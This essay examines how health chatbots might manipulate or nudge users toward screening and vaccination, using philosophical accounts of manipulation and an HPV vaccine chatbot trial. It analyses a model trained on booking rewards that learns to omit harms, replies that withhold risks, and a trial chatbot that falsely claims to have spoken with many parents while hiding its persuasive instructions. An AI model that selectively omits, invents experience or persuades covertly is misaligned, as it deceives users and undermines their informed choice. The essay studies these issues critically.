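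Nagging is the difficult case for this view. A parent who finally buys a teenager the phone they have been nagging for may have no false beliefs and no misplaced feelings. In his 2025 version of the view, Noggle replies that giving in is a mistake because the parent acts against their own better judgement. This does not seem right for every parent, since some will have sensibly decided that an evening's peace is worth buying the phone.

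Philosophers also disagree about which standard determines what counts as a mistake. Klenk repeats Anne Barnhill's example of Mike, who thinks New York is dangerous and tells his adult daughter Janice that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes there. Janice feels so guilty that she cancels the trip, and Mike sincerely believes that she ought to feel guilty. Noggle's 1996 account uses the influencer's own standard, so it implies that Mike has not tried to induce a mistake. If the standard is objective and Janice's guilt is excessive, he has manipulated her. The same disagreement applies to a health official who sincerely thinks that everybody should dread a disease.

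### Hidden influence and careless influence

In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define online manipulation as the use of information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert if the person is unaware of it and could not easily become aware of it. Cambridge Analytica is the kind of case they have in mind. Sunstein's *Manipulation* recounts how the firm obtained data on about 87 million Facebook users, built psychological profiles from it and used them to target political messages. Voters who saw these messages had little chance of discovering why they were shown them.

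Klenk argues that manipulation can also be completely open. Mike's guilt trip is one example. In another, which Klenk takes from Gorin, a worker competing for a promotion tries to get a rival, a recovering alcoholic, to start drinking again. The worker drinks in front of the rival, offers drinks and praises drunkenness, without hiding the purpose. The rival eventually relapses and loses the promotion.

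Klenk also objects to the claim that manipulation must be hidden. Suppose a car salesman tries to exploit a buyer's pride by asking what their colleagues will think of the car, and the buyer sees through it. If manipulation must be hidden, the salesman did not manipulate this buyer, although doing exactly the same thing to a less alert buyer could have counted as manipulation. The claim would also suggest that people can prevent manipulation by being more alert, which shifts responsibility from the salesman to the buyer. Defenders could say that manipulation is *attempted* hidden influence. That definition would cover the salesman, but not the worker who hides nothing.

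Klenk's alternative is that manipulation is careless influence. It has two conditions:

- The manipulator aims for someone to do, think or feel something, and uses some method to bring this about.
- The manipulator disregards whether the method reveals to that person any reasons they have for doing, thinking or feeling it.

A manipulator would have chosen the same method of influence even if it had not shown the person their reasons. Klenk applies this test to Headspace, a meditation app that sends users reminders. The reminders are not manipulative if the designers chose them to show users why they might want to meditate, but they are if the designers would have sent them anyway to keep people using the app.

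This definition covers the guilt trip, the drinks and the salesman, whether or not anyone notices the influence. Its weakness is that it also covers many ordinary sales. It can even apply to the counts reply. If a deployer tests fifty wordings and keeps the full counts only because they produced the most bookings, Klenk would have to call its conduct manipulative, even though the user would receive the same words from a deployer that wanted to inform them. Klenk accepts this breadth, arguing that manipulation is not always wrong.

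### The four replies compared

The table applies these definitions to the screening example, on the assumption that the deployer chose the counts reply to inform users and worded the other three replies to get more users to book.

| Account | Counts reply | Percentage reply | Family reply | Booking reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faden, Beauchamp and King | Persuasion | Manipulation, by slanting information | Manipulation, by guilt or fear | Manipulation, by withholding information |
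| Blumenthal-Barby (type only) | Reason and argument | Bypassing, by framing, and omission | Mostly countering, by emotion and social pressure | Omission |
| Gorin | No | Yes | Yes, if it would have been used whatever the user's reasons | Yes |
| Noggle | No | Yes, if the deployer expects users to overestimate the benefit | Only if it induces unfitting emotion or misplaced attention | Yes, if the deployer expects users to underestimate the harms |
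| Susser and colleagues | No | Yes, since users rarely notice the missing figures | No, since the appeal is open | Yes |
| Klenk | No | Yes | Yes, if the deployer cared only about bookings | Yes |
| Sunstein | No | To a large degree | To a small degree, since the user has all the counts | To a large degree |

The accounts largely agree about the percentage and booking replies, as long as the deployer worded them to get bookings. They disagree about the family reply, which is open and complete but appeals to emotion. They would also disagree about the percentage reply if the chatbot had given the 25% only to be brief. The reply might still be manipulative under an objective standard of mistakes, but not under an account that requires an intention to exploit a weakness.

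Some philosophers doubt that any definition will settle such cases. Shlomo Cohen treats manipulation as a cluster of features, such as exploiting a weakness or lacking transparency, none of which is always necessary. Barnhill suggests asking which feature of an influence prompted the complaint, and whether that feature is objectionable. In the percentage reply, the feature is the missing baseline, and in the family reply, it is the mention of the children.

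### A true but one-sided statement

People can deceive others without saying anything false. Sunstein gives the example of a seller who truthfully tells a naive buyer that a house has needed no repairs for ten years, even though it will clearly need plenty in the next six months. This is an easy case because the seller is trying to create a false belief.

It is harder to judge a speaker who leaves things out to lead someone to a conclusion the speaker sincerely believes. Brown discusses Craig, a patient whose doctor talks at length about the virtues of assistive technologies and says very little about their downsides. The philosopher who devised the example presented it as persuasion. Brown agrees, but argues that persuasion can also be manipulative, since persuaders commonly select their reasons to produce a particular result. Listeners generally assume that a speaker will mention whatever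 is relevant, so Craig will naturally infer that there are no downsides worth worrying about.

On Noggle's 1996 account, the doctor may be innocent if he thinks Craig is coming to see the matter correctly. Klenk's account is stricter. Besides believing that Craig has good reasons to use the technology, the doctor must care whether the conversation shows Craig what those reasons are. Likewise, a deployer could not defend the booking reply by proving that screening would be good for this user.

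But every reply omits something, and Jones and Bergen (2024) suggest in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* that there may be no clear line between rational and manipulative persuasion when a speaker uses facts selectively. Sunstein grants that people could reasonably call even a truthful, mandatory label about genetically modified ingredients manipulative if it focuses shoppers' attention on something that gives no objective cause for concern.

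Brown offers the most useful way to distinguish these cases, which is to ask how the speaker decided what to leave out. Someone who wants to inform omits what the listener would not find relevant, given the listener's own values, while someone who wants to persuade omits what might prevent the intended result. The booking reply omits the risk of needless treatment because knowing about it could well change the user's mind about screening.

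### An appeal to fear that fits the danger

Fear can be a correct response to a risk. If a user describes crushing chest pain spreading down one arm, a chatbot should tell them to call an ambulance, which may well frighten them. Someone who stayed calm would probably have misunderstood the situation.

Brown imagines an anti-smoking campaign that asks smokers to picture their families watching them struggle to breathe, tells them that most people have quit, and shows them photographs of diseased lungs. Brown thinks such a campaign could make some smokers' beliefs more accurate by making their reasons to quit more vivid. But a public agency cannot easily tailor the message so each reader feels the right amount of fear, and this campaign seems designed to make people quit whether or not they understand the risk better. Blumenthal-Barby, by contrast, argues that graphic portrayals of smoking's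 dangers are not obviously manipulative, even when they tell people nothing new.

Definitions of manipulation differ sharply on appeals to fear. Faden and colleagues count trading on fear as manipulation. Susser and colleagues' definition would not count an open appeal to fear, even if it caused wild panic. For Klenk, the answer would depend on why the speaker chose the appeal. Only Noggle's account considers whether the fear fits the danger, which seems the right test for a message about health.

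Nobody can say how much fear suits a risk as small as 4 in 1,000, though mild concern seems reasonable and constant dread does not. The family reply can still count as manipulation on Noggle's account, because it can direct the user's attention to the wrong place even when the emotion is fitting. The user's children would suffer if their parent died of the disease, but needless treatment would affect them too, and it is five times as likely as being saved by the test. The chatbot mentions the children only as a reason to be screened. A user who thinks of the children only in connection with death gives too little attention to the harms of screening, even after seeing all the figures.

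### Does manipulation need an intention?

Most of these definitions refer to what the manipulator intends. *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (Werner, 2024) describes Noggle's account as one in which an agent intentionally influences someone's attitudes. But people can manipulate without a conscious plan. In Kate Manne's example, Joan sends extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents make them feel guilty, and Joan is manipulating them without consciously intending to. Marcia Baron argues that it is enough to want someone to do something and be reckless about how one gets them to do it.

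It is hard to say whether influence is manipulative when its source has no mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tests versions of a website and keeps those that increase some behaviour. The resulting website could easily have features that people would call manipulative if a designer had chosen them deliberately. Language models make the problem harder, because researchers disagree about whether these models have beliefs or intentions.

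One solution is to attribute the intention to the deployer. This works well for the booking reply, since the deployer wrote the instruction to secure a booking and the chatbot is its instrument, as a leaflet would be. It works less well if nobody chose the misleading part. Suppose the deployer gave no such instruction, but trained the model further by rewarding conversations that ended in a booking. The model now doesn't mention the harm of needless treatment because replies that left it out earned more reward. The deployer wanted bookings, but never decided to hide this harm and may not know that the model omits it.

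Another solution is to look at what the system was optimised for. Jones and Bergen list three possible sources of persuasive or deceptive behaviour in a language model: examples in its training text, rewards during later training, and instructions in the prompt. They call deception strategic when it depends on particular rewards or instructions, so that the system would give true answers under different ones. Researchers could test for this by putting the user's question to the model several hundred times with the instruction to secure bookings, and several hundred times with an instruction to inform. If the 5 needless treatments appeared in most of the answers under the instruction to inform and hardly any under the instruction to secure bookings, the omission would depend on the instruction. The experiment would separate a systematic omission from a random one, though it would not show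 that the model intends anything. Testing the effect of rewards would require a second version of the model, trained without them.

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) defines manipulation in AI outputs by its means and likely effects, without requiring intention. Jones and Bergen note that removing mental terms from the definition of deception puts random errors in the same category as misleading behaviour that responds to rewards, although the second may be more dangerous.

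On Klenk's account, a manipulator must still aim to influence someone, but need not aim to mislead them. The deployer that rewarded bookings therefore manipulated users even if it never knew about the omission, because it wanted them to book and did not care whether the replies showed them their reasons for or against booking. Brown adds a reason to be sceptical when communicators plead ignorance. Some misleading effects are so predictable that a communicator who wanted to avoid them would have written something else. After decades of research on relative risks, a deployer that tells people only about a 25% reduction should know that many of them will be misled.

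Whether the model itself manipulates anyone is less clear. Klenk suggested in 2021 that machines might be unable to influence people without manipulating them, because most could not understand causes, let alone reasons for action. That argument is much weaker now that chatbots can explain in detail the reasons for and against a test. If a model has no aims, it fails Klenk's first condition and cannot manipulate anyone in the strict sense. Some philosophers say that technologies manipulate in a looser sense, or that their influence is "manipulation-like".

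For most practical purposes the deployer matters more, because it can be held responsible and can change the system. But on most of these accounts, the booking reply would not be manipulation if it left out the harms only for brevity.

### Is manipulation always wrong?

In *Manipulation, Welfare, and Dignity*, Sunstein (2016) separates three questions: what manipulation is, what is wrong with it, and when it might be justified anyway. People often confuse these questions because "manipulative" is usually a criticism. Most philosophers avoid definitions that make all manipulation wrong. If manipulation meant wrongful influence, people would have to decide that the booking reply was wrong before they could call it manipulative, so calling it manipulative could not help them decide.

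People object even to manipulation that benefits them, so harm cannot be the only thing wrong with it. Sunstein gives two broader reasons. The first, which is Kantian, is that manipulation insults people's dignity and fails to respect their autonomy. The second concerns welfare, since a manipulator's choice replaces that of the person affected, who usually knows more about their own life. The welfare reason is especially strong for screening, because a deployer does not know how much a particular user would mind a false alarm.

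Researchers disagree about how manipulation relates to autonomy. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2018), in *Online Manipulation*, argue that manipulation undermines autonomy by subverting a person's power to decide. Klenk and Hancock (2019), in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, reply that someone can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so researchers need evidence before they conclude that a manipulative technology reduces autonomy. Blumenthal-Barby would look at each case separately and ask whether the influence blocks or burdens the person's options, whether they know about it, and how they would feel about it if they did. The relationship matters too, because a patient can reasonably expect more openness from a doctor than a customer expects from a salesman.

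Manipulation may sometimes be the right thing to do, even if something is always wrong with it. Suppose Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into keeping to her decision. Many people would say that Irving acted rightly, but that it would have been better to find an honest way to help. On this view, manipulation is *pro tanto* wrong, meaning that there is always a reason against it, though other considerations can outweigh that reason. A different view is that manipulation is only *prima facie* wrong, meaning that people should presume it is wrong, but that in some situations, such as misdirection in a card game, there is nothing wrong with it.

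Sunstein thinks a doctor might be justified in manipulating a patient to reduce a serious health risk. The argument is most convincing for someone like a smoker who desperately wants to quit, because, as with Tonya, the manipulation supports a decision they have already made. The user in the screening example has declined the test, though for a bad reason, so a deployer that manipulates them into booking is not helping them carry out their own decision. With vaccination, protecting other people might also help justify manipulation. But if manipulation is *pro tanto* wrong, the deployer would still have to consider whether an honest reply would do nearly as well. A chatbot can usually include the missing harms in a single sentence, so the deployer can rarely claim that honesty was too burdensome.

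An influence can also be unacceptable without being manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions someone who keeps offering rational arguments to a person who has every right to decide for themselves and has made clear that the arguments are unwelcome. Similarly, a chatbot might bring up the full counts every time the user returned, whatever they had come to ask about. It would not be tricking them or hiding anything, but once the user had understood the figures and declined the test again, they could reasonably expect it to stop.

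## Is it acceptable to nudge people towards vaccination or screening?

A chatbot can get more people to book a test or a vaccine by nudging them, without hiding any facts or removing any options. According to Zameska (2024), in *Why we should not "help bad choosers"*, health services already use nudges, and most screening nudges come before the test itself.

### The nudges available to a chatbot

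| Nudge | What the chatbot does | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Lists "book the test" above "find out more" and "decline" | Draws attention to the first option |
| Default | Reserves a slot on Thursday unless the user cancels it | Makes a booking the result of doing nothing |
| Reminder | Writes again a few days later | Brings back something the user may have forgotten |
| Social norm | Mentions that most people of the user's age have had the test | Changes what the user believes about other people |
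| Gain or loss wording | Describes lives saved with the test, or lives lost without it | Changes how large or urgent the benefit seems |

Defaults and reminders can leave a person's beliefs about risk unchanged. If the chatbot in the screening example reserves a slot for the user, they may go because cancelling is a nuisance, while still believing they have no risk. Social norms and wording do affect beliefs, though sometimes the wrong ones. A user who hears that most people have had the test may conclude that the disease is common.

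Some nudges help people accept a correction. In *Nudges in a post-truth world*, the philosopher Neil Levy uses the term "nudges to reason" for nudges that change behaviour by making people more responsive to genuine evidence. One example is choosing a source the listener will not dismiss. A user who distrusts the health ministry might take the same figures seriously if the chatbot quoted them from a patients' charity.

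Software can also fit the nudge to the person. Koh, Swanepoel and colleagues (2021), in *Digital health promotion*, describe phones that build a profile of their owner from sensor data and send suggestions at a suitable moment. The legal scholar Karen Yeung calls such suggestions "hypernudges". A clinic's letter gives everybody the same default, whereas a chatbot could learn that one user follows the crowd and another gives in at the second reminder.

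### Why nudge at all?

Sunstein, who popularised nudging with the economist Richard Thaler, argues that people always choose within some arrangement of the options, which he calls choice architecture. A chatbot that offers to book a test, explain it or drop the subject has to mention one of these first. If any order will influence some users, the deployer might as well pick the one that does them most good. Sunstein (2015) adds in *Nudges, Agency, Navigability, and Abstraction* that nudged people keep their agency because they remain free to choose. For example, the user with a slot on Thursday can cancel it in one message.

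Nudges can also help people do what they already want to do. Plenty of people intend to have a flu jab but never do. Thaler and Sunstein hold that a nudge should make people better off "as judged by themselves", and van den Hoven (2020), in *Nudging for others' sake*, explains this standard as a protection against unwarranted paternalism. By this standard, there is very little wrong with reminding someone who has decided to have the jab. Reserving a slot for someone who has declined it is much harder to defend, because the deployer is relying on its own judgement of what is good for them.

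In *Exploring the phenomenon and ethical issues of AI paternalism in health apps*, Kühler (2021) doubts that the general consent users give by opening a health app covers all such nudges. People who let a friend influence their everyday decisions can still object if the friend hides a worthwhile option because he or she thinks it would do them no good. Similarly, someone who uses a health chatbot has not thereby agreed to let it leave "decline" off the list of options.

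### Freedom and control

The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch accept that nudges barely affect people's freedom, if freedom means the range of options they have. They object to the effect of nudges on autonomy, which they understand as people's control over their own evaluation and deliberation. Collins (2018), in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?*, quotes their argument. An employer who adds a voluntary pension plan gives employees another option, but if the employer designs the plan around employees' known weaknesses so that they will save more, their actions partly reflect the employer's tactics.

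Hausman and Welch think this can be worse than open force. They compare a law that punishes drivers for not wearing seat belts with a hypothetical subliminal message on television that makes viewers brush their teeth. The driver resents the law but knows about it and decides to obey, while the viewer never gets to consider the matter. Most nudges are far weaker than the subliminal message, and a reserved slot is not hidden, so the objection applies less to ordinary nudges.

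Sunstein argues that some influence is inevitable. Hausman and Welch concede that if nobody can avoid shaping a choice, shaping it must be permissible. But they maintain that deliberate shaping, unlike chance, "still imposes the will of one agent on another". *After the Pandemic*, which discusses attempts to change social norms, replies that whether a designed influence limits autonomy depends on its effect on the people it reaches. This seems right, if incomplete, because a user who misses a test through inertia is no more in control than one who attends through inertia.

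Much of the influence is avoidable, though. A chatbot has to put its options in some order, but it can vary the order between users, and it doesn't need to reserve a slot. It could ask whether the user wants to book, hear more or do neither. Hausman and Welch do not object to requiring people to choose, because this counteracts inertia without pushing anyone in a particular direction.

Hausman and Welch propose rational persuasion as an alternative to nudging, but people may accept a good argument because of the speaker's smile or air of authority. They answer that a speaker who offers facts and valid arguments still has a different aim from one who exploits inattention. This distinction is harder to apply to a chatbot's deployer, which may sincerely want users to understand the test and also want them to book it.

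### Can a nudge be a reason?

Levy (2019), in *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink*, argues that well-designed nudges give people reasons, whereas both sides usually assume that nudges bypass reasoning. A default often works as an implicit recommendation, because people suppose that whoever set it thought it was a good option. Following a recommendation from someone who knows more is rational.

Levy discusses an experiment in which lung specialists read about a patient. In one group, 54% ordered a CT scan. The researchers told another group that a scan had already been ordered but not yet carried out, and 71% of that group let it go ahead. The researchers attributed the difference to an irrational bias towards leaving things as they are. Levy replies that another doctor's decision to order the scan is evidence that the patient needs it.

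*Nudging to donate organs* offers two explanations for why someone follows such a recommendation. They may have had no settled preference, so the default determined their choice, or they may want whatever the experts recommend, so the default gave them what they wanted. A booking record doesn't show which explanation is right, or whether the person noticed the default at all.

A default is stronger or weaker evidence depending on who set it and why. A slot reserved by a clinic that has read the user's records is a fairly good sign that the test would suit them, but the same slot is a poor sign if it comes from a deployer that earns a fee for each test. Levy accepts that a nudge can threaten autonomy by giving people bad reasons, much as a lie does. When the right choice depends on the user's preferences, even honest experts can offer only limited evidence, because they do not know how much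 this user would mind a false alarm.

Other philosophers doubt that engaging someone's reason is enough to make a nudge acceptable. Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, argues that people can reason well under a nudge while its designer relies on them to guide themselves towards the designer's own ends. Geoff Keeling objected that Levy had failed to show that even nudges to reason respect autonomy. Levy (2017), in *Nudges to reason*, answered that Keeling had shown at most that such nudges may threaten autonomy when used in certain ways. That is a fair reply, but the deployer still has to show that its own nudge does not threaten autonomy.

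If, as Levy argues, a default is acceptable because it implicitly recommends an option, a chatbot's deployer loses nothing of value by stating the recommendation and letting the user choose. A cafeteria may have to recommend fruit implicitly, by placing it at eye level, because it has no easy way to explain the placement, but a chatbot can write "I think this test is worth having" and give its reasons. If bookings fall sharply once an open recommendation replaces the default, the default was probably working largely through inertia.

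### "Bad choosers" and the values inside a test

Zameska argues against the "help bad choosers argument" for nudging, which says that people often choose badly about screening and that a nudge can bring their choices closer to what they themselves value. Zameska's reply builds on Biddle's work on cancer screening and depends on epistemic risk, the risk of being wrong in the course of producing knowledge.

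1. The argument justifies a nudge only if the nudge serves the patient's own values and preferences.
2. Everyone who designs or runs a screening programme must make decisions under uncertainty, and can be wrong in more than one direction. A low threshold for a positive PSA result sends more healthy men for biopsies, while a high one misses more cancers.
3. Evidence alone cannot settle which mistake is worse, so whoever sets the threshold must rely on values.
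4. Similar judgements occur throughout screening. Officials make them when they promote a test or decide how broadly to define a disease, and pathologists make them when they grade a doubtful sample.
5. Patients cannot easily find out what these values are, and may not share them.
6. A nudge towards screening therefore steers people partly by other people's values, and its defenders cannot justify it by saying that it serves the patient's own.

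Suppose the laboratory in the screening example could lower its threshold, which would prevent one more death for every 5,000 people screened but raise false alarms from 100 to 200 in every 1,000. Someone who dreads the disease might want the lower threshold, and someone who dreads biopsies might want the higher one, but the laboratory will use the same threshold for both. Zameska adds that a patient who doesn't know about such decisions cannot make a fully informed choice to opt out.

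Defenders could instead say that the programme reflects what most people want. Zameska answers that this gives up the appeal to individual autonomy, which made the argument attractive. Defenders could also say that outside influences are harmless as long as they help people pursue their own ends. Zameska replies that the hidden values affect which results and options people can choose between, and so may steer them away from those ends.

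The argument is a good objection to the claim that a nudge merely helps people follow their own values, but a weaker objection to nudging itself than it seems. The laboratory uses the same threshold for people who book unprompted, so the nudge does not introduce those values. The argument also applies equally to an explicit recommendation to be screened. Zameska does not present it as decisive, accepts that other grounds such as health benefits could justify nudging, and says that disclosing the values would greatly weaken the objection. A chatbot could disclose them more easily than a letter could. It could explain in two sentences that a lower threshold would find more cancers and cause more false alarms, though few deployers will know every judgement that went into a test.

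The phrase "as judged by themselves" raises another difficulty. Hausman, in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, notes that behavioural economists have found that people lack a stable ranking of their options. The user may favour the test after reading about deaths prevented and oppose it after reading about false alarms. If neither is the user's real preference, the deployer has no preference on which to base its nudge. Gigerenzer (2015), in *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism*, does not object to nudges as such, but rejects justifying them by people's irrationality, because this suggests that education is hopeless. A deployer should at least try giving absolute risks before it concludes that users are bad choosers.

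### Small effects

Nudges probably achieve less than their early supporters thought. *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications* (Dung, 2025) reports a comparison between published academic studies and 126 trials by two large American nudge units. Nudges changed behaviour by an average of 8.7 percentage points in the academic studies and 1.4 in the units' trials. The researchers had the results of every trial the units ran, whereas journals tend to publish the successes. Some nudges may do much better than these averages.

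A weak nudge barely threatens anyone's autonomy, but Dung argues that as a nudge gets weaker, its benefits shrink faster than the objections to it. If a deployer nudges a million people towards the test in the screening example and uptake rises by 1.4 percentage points, 14,000 more people have the test. This prevents 14 deaths and causes 1,400 false alarms and 70 courses of needless treatment. The other 986,000 people do what they would have done anyway, but the deployer tried to steer them too. If that attempt was secretive or disrespectful, its failure does not entirely excuse it.

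### What doctors and lay people think of nudges

In *Perspectives on using decision-making nudges in physician-patient communications*, Fridman, Hart and colleagues (2018) asked 89 resident physicians and 336 lay people about two invented patients with incurable cancer. One patient wanted chemotherapy, but the doctor thought hospice care would be better. The other wanted hospice care, but the doctor favoured chemotherapy. In some versions the doctor used a nudge, and in others decided against it. To nudge the patient towards hospice care, the doctor talked about what the patient would gain, such as meaningful time with family. To nudge the patient towards chemotherapy, the doctor mentioned a recent patient who had done well on it. The patients did not know that these remarks would make them more likely to agree.

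Both groups preferred the doctor who nudged. In the chemotherapy case, lay people's wish for their own doctor to act this way rose from 3.3 to 5.4 on a seven-point scale. Reading that the patient was making a mistake made no difference to their view of the nudge. This is surprising because defenders usually justify nudges as a remedy for mistakes, though participants may have assumed the patient was making one even when they hadn't read that.

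The groups differed over which treatment the nudge should encourage. Physicians thought the nudge towards hospice care more ethical than lay people did (6.1 against 5.3), while lay people liked the nudge towards chemotherapy more than physicians did (5.4 against 4.5). Fridman and colleagues connect this with earlier findings that physicians tend to choose less aggressive care for themselves, and that people support nudges that match their own views.

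The survey is some evidence that people don't find all nudging insulting. Lay people thought the doctor respected the patient's autonomy about equally with and without the hospice nudge. But they were judging a stranger's case with the nudge explained to them, which is very different from consenting to a nudge in their own care. The doctor who decided against the nudge may also have seemed half-hearted, and nobody compared the nudge with a full and frank explanation. Most importantly, a majority cannot consent for the minority. If 80% of users approve of default bookings for a screening test, the other 20% may be the people whose values weigh against having it. Approval also doesn't make one patient's success with chemotherapy representative of how patients usually do.

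*Nudge for governmental change in health policy* (2026) reports that, in the ethical debate about healthcare, nudges that encourage people to think have more support than those that quietly change a default.

### Why vaccination and screening differ

When a vaccine stops people from passing on an infection, a deployer can justify nudging as a way to protect others rather than the user. Van den Hoven calls such nudges other-regarding, and examines those that hospitals use to get their staff vaccinated against flu. On average, fewer than 30% of healthcare workers in European countries have the vaccine. A nurse who sees no need for it would not judge themselves better off for having it, so a nudge needs a different justification.

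Van den Hoven considers several justifications for nudging people towards vaccination. The benefit to frail patients supports nudging but is not sufficient, since masks and staying at home when ill also protect them. John Stuart Mill's harm principle allows society to coerce people to prevent harm to others, so it is an awkward fit for something as mild as a nudge. Solidarity, a shared willingness to bear burdens for others, looks more promising, especially alongside a nurse's professional duty to patients. Most chatbot users have no such duty, so the case for nudging them is weaker, though they could still infect neighbours and relatives.

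Whether a nudge is acceptable depends on its method as well as its purpose. Van den Hoven asks whether people can easily opt out, whether the nudge is transparent, whether it works, and whether something less intrusive would do. One proposed campaign would have vaccinated hospital staff wear a red dot on their name badges. Opting out would be hard, because patients might refuse care from a nurse without a dot. The same reasoning would rule out a chatbot that told a user's family that the user had declined. If walk-in hours work as well as default appointments, a hospital should choose them because they are less intrusive.

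Nudges also look better when the alternative is compulsion. *Nudging Immunity*, which argues for vaccinating children at school by default, compares this with American rules that keep unvaccinated children out of school and Australian ones that withdraw childcare benefits. Parents can refuse a default without being penalised. They are also deciding for their child, so a nudge that protects the child is not simply paternalism towards the parent.

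Most cancer screening protects only the person tested, and whether it is worthwhile often depends on that person's preferences, so the deployer cannot assume that it would be good for them. Booking an appointment by default therefore needs more justification for a PSA test than for a vaccine that protects a ward of frail patients. A reminder is easier to defend in both cases, provided that the user has already decided to go.

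Vaccination and some screening can both protect other people, though to different degrees. A tuberculosis test, for example, can find someone who is infectious. *The Ethical Significance of Post-Vaccination COVID-19 Transmission Dynamics* argues that COVID-19 vaccines reduce transmission too modestly and too briefly for the harm principle alone to justify coercion. A nudge needs less justification than coercion, but a deployer that appeals to the protection of others should know how much protection the vaccine gives them, and for how long.

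A nudge can also be justified when it protects only the person being nudged. Tetanus does not spread from person to person, so a booster protects only the person who gets it. But few well-informed people would refuse one after a dirty wound, so a chatbot that reserved a slot for a user with such a wound would very likely be helping them do what they wanted. Reserving a PSA test by default, however, would lead many men into screening that they might have declined if they had thought about it.

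## Must a chatbot say that it is trying to persuade?

Users can't see whether a chatbot's deployer has told it to change their minds. One trial tested chatbots that tried to get parents to vaccinate their children against HPV, a sexually transmitted virus that can cause cervical and other cancers. The researchers published both the instruction to change parents' minds and the text that parents saw, so anyone can compare them.

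### The HPV vaccine trial

Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025) recruited parents in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada through online survey panels for *Conversations with AI Chatbots Increase Short-Term Vaccine Intentions But Do Not Outperform*. Each parent had a child who was old enough for the vaccine but, as far as the parent knew, had not had it. In a first survey, they rated 13 possible reasons for hesitating. On average, they put the likelihood of vaccinating the child within a year at 27 out of 100.

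The researchers then randomly assigned 1,297 parents to four groups of about the same size. One group received no message. Another read about 600 words of official health material from their own country. The third talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which by default wrote long replies with bullet points. The fourth talked to the same model, instructed to be conversational and to write no more than three sentences at a time. Reading and chatting both lasted at least three minutes. The figures below show how much more the stated likelihood of vaccinating rose in each of the last three groups than in the group with no message.

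| Group | Immediately | After 15 days | After 45 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official material | 13.5 points | 6.1 points | 5.9 points |
| Default chatbot | 12.1 points | 3.3 points | 3.7 points |
| Conversational chatbot | 8.4 points | 3.8 points | 3.0 points |

The default chatbot did about as well as the official material at first, and the conversational one did 5 points worse. This may be partly because the conversational chatbot wrote less than half as much (373 words on average, compared with 821), so parents probably read fewer reasons to vaccinate.

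At 45 days, only the gain from the official material was clearly greater than zero. Penn LDI's *How the U.S. Can Regulate AI Without Stifling Health Care Innovation*, which notes that JAMA Network Open published the trial in June 2026, concludes that the chatbot's effect faded while the official material's effect lasted. But the official material was only 2 to 3 points ahead of the chatbots by then, and chance could explain both differences. The trial gives good reason to doubt that these chatbots were better than a web page, but it doesn't establish that they were worse. Newer models might also do better than GPT-4o, a 2024 model.

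None of the three approaches had a detectable effect on vaccination itself. By day 45, only 82 parents had reported that their child had received a dose. The odds of vaccination were 57% higher with the official material than with no message, 72% higher with the default chatbot and 14% higher with the conversational one. With so few vaccinations, these differences could be due to chance, though the trial could also have missed a useful effect. Scheffler mentions a trial in China in which two weeks of access to a chatbot made parents more likely to vaccinate their daughters or book an appointment. The comparison group in that trial received no intervention, so official material might have worked just as well.

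### The instruction, the screen and the conversation

The system prompt for both chatbots gave the goal as "to very effectively persuade parents" to have their child vaccinated. It told the model to acknowledge parents' concerns, correct any false beliefs with facts, persuade parents of the vaccine's benefits and keep them engaged over several turns.

Parents saw a different description. They read that they would talk to an AI chatbot and that the purpose was to "see how humans and AI can engage around complicated topics". They were asked to be open and honest, and to remember that "AI is neutral and nonjudgmental".

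In its sample conversation, the default chatbot began by offering "the information you need to make the best choice for your child". It also mentioned questions from "many parents I've spoken with".

A parent about to discuss a vaccine could easily take the word "neutral" on the screen to mean that the chatbot favoured neither decision, which was false. The researchers may only have meant that the chatbot would not judge parents who doubt a vaccine, since those parents may expect disapproval. The offer of information was more defensible because parents remained free to choose, but it concealed that the deployer had already decided which choice was best. The remark about other parents was untrue. The researchers' software sent the model only the system prompt and the current conversation, so it had no record of talking to anyone else.

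The model also had personal information that it did not mention. The researchers inserted each parent's top-rated reason for hesitating into the prompt and told the model to raise it in its first message as a concern that parents had expressed. The conversational chatbot opened its sample conversation by saying that some parents wonder whether the vaccine is necessary. If it followed the prompt, this was the parent's main concern. The parent later asked why other parents were worried, apparently without realising that the topic had come from their own survey answers.

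Other parents did have this worry, and hearing that a doubt is common may make it easier to discuss. The screen had also told parents that the conversation would cover topics from the earlier survey. Still, the chatbot could have said, "In your last survey, you told us you weren't sure the vaccine was necessary." The parent would then have known what information the chatbot had about them and why it had raised the subject.

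The medical content seems to have been sound. A clinician reviewed 50 replies and judged them all accurate and clinically appropriate. If the clinician was right about all 50, the error rate among replies of this kind is very probably below 6%. However, the researchers drew the sample from replies that another model had rated high in evidence, so it is weak evidence about the rest. The clinician also did not assess whether whole conversations were balanced. In both sample conversations, the model described side effects only after the parent asked. The default chatbot then gave a reasonably full list, including fainting, but a parent who never asked might not have heard about the side effects.

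### What research requires

Researchers sometimes have good reasons not to announce what they are testing. Parents who knew that the chatbot was meant to persuade them might have reported a higher likelihood of vaccinating to please the researchers, or a lower one to show their independence. Either response would have made the conversation's effect harder to measure. For a similar reason, Sehgal and colleagues left at least a week between the first survey and the conversations.

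The risk to parents was also low, because the chatbots encouraged them to accept a vaccine that health authorities in all three countries recommend. An ethics board at the University of Pennsylvania approved the study, and Sehgal and colleagues report that all participants gave informed consent. Their manuscript and its supplement do not reproduce the consent form or describe a debriefing, in which researchers explain a study's purpose to participants afterwards. It is therefore unclear whether parents ever learned that the chatbot had been trying to persuade them.

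The trial's public registry entry, which MedPath reproduces as *Conversations With AI Chatbots Increase Short-Term Vaccine Intentions But Do Not Outperform*, describes the goal as testing whether chatbots can "persuade vaccine-hesitant parents". But the researchers created the entry after the study had ended, so it could not have informed anyone deciding whether to take part.

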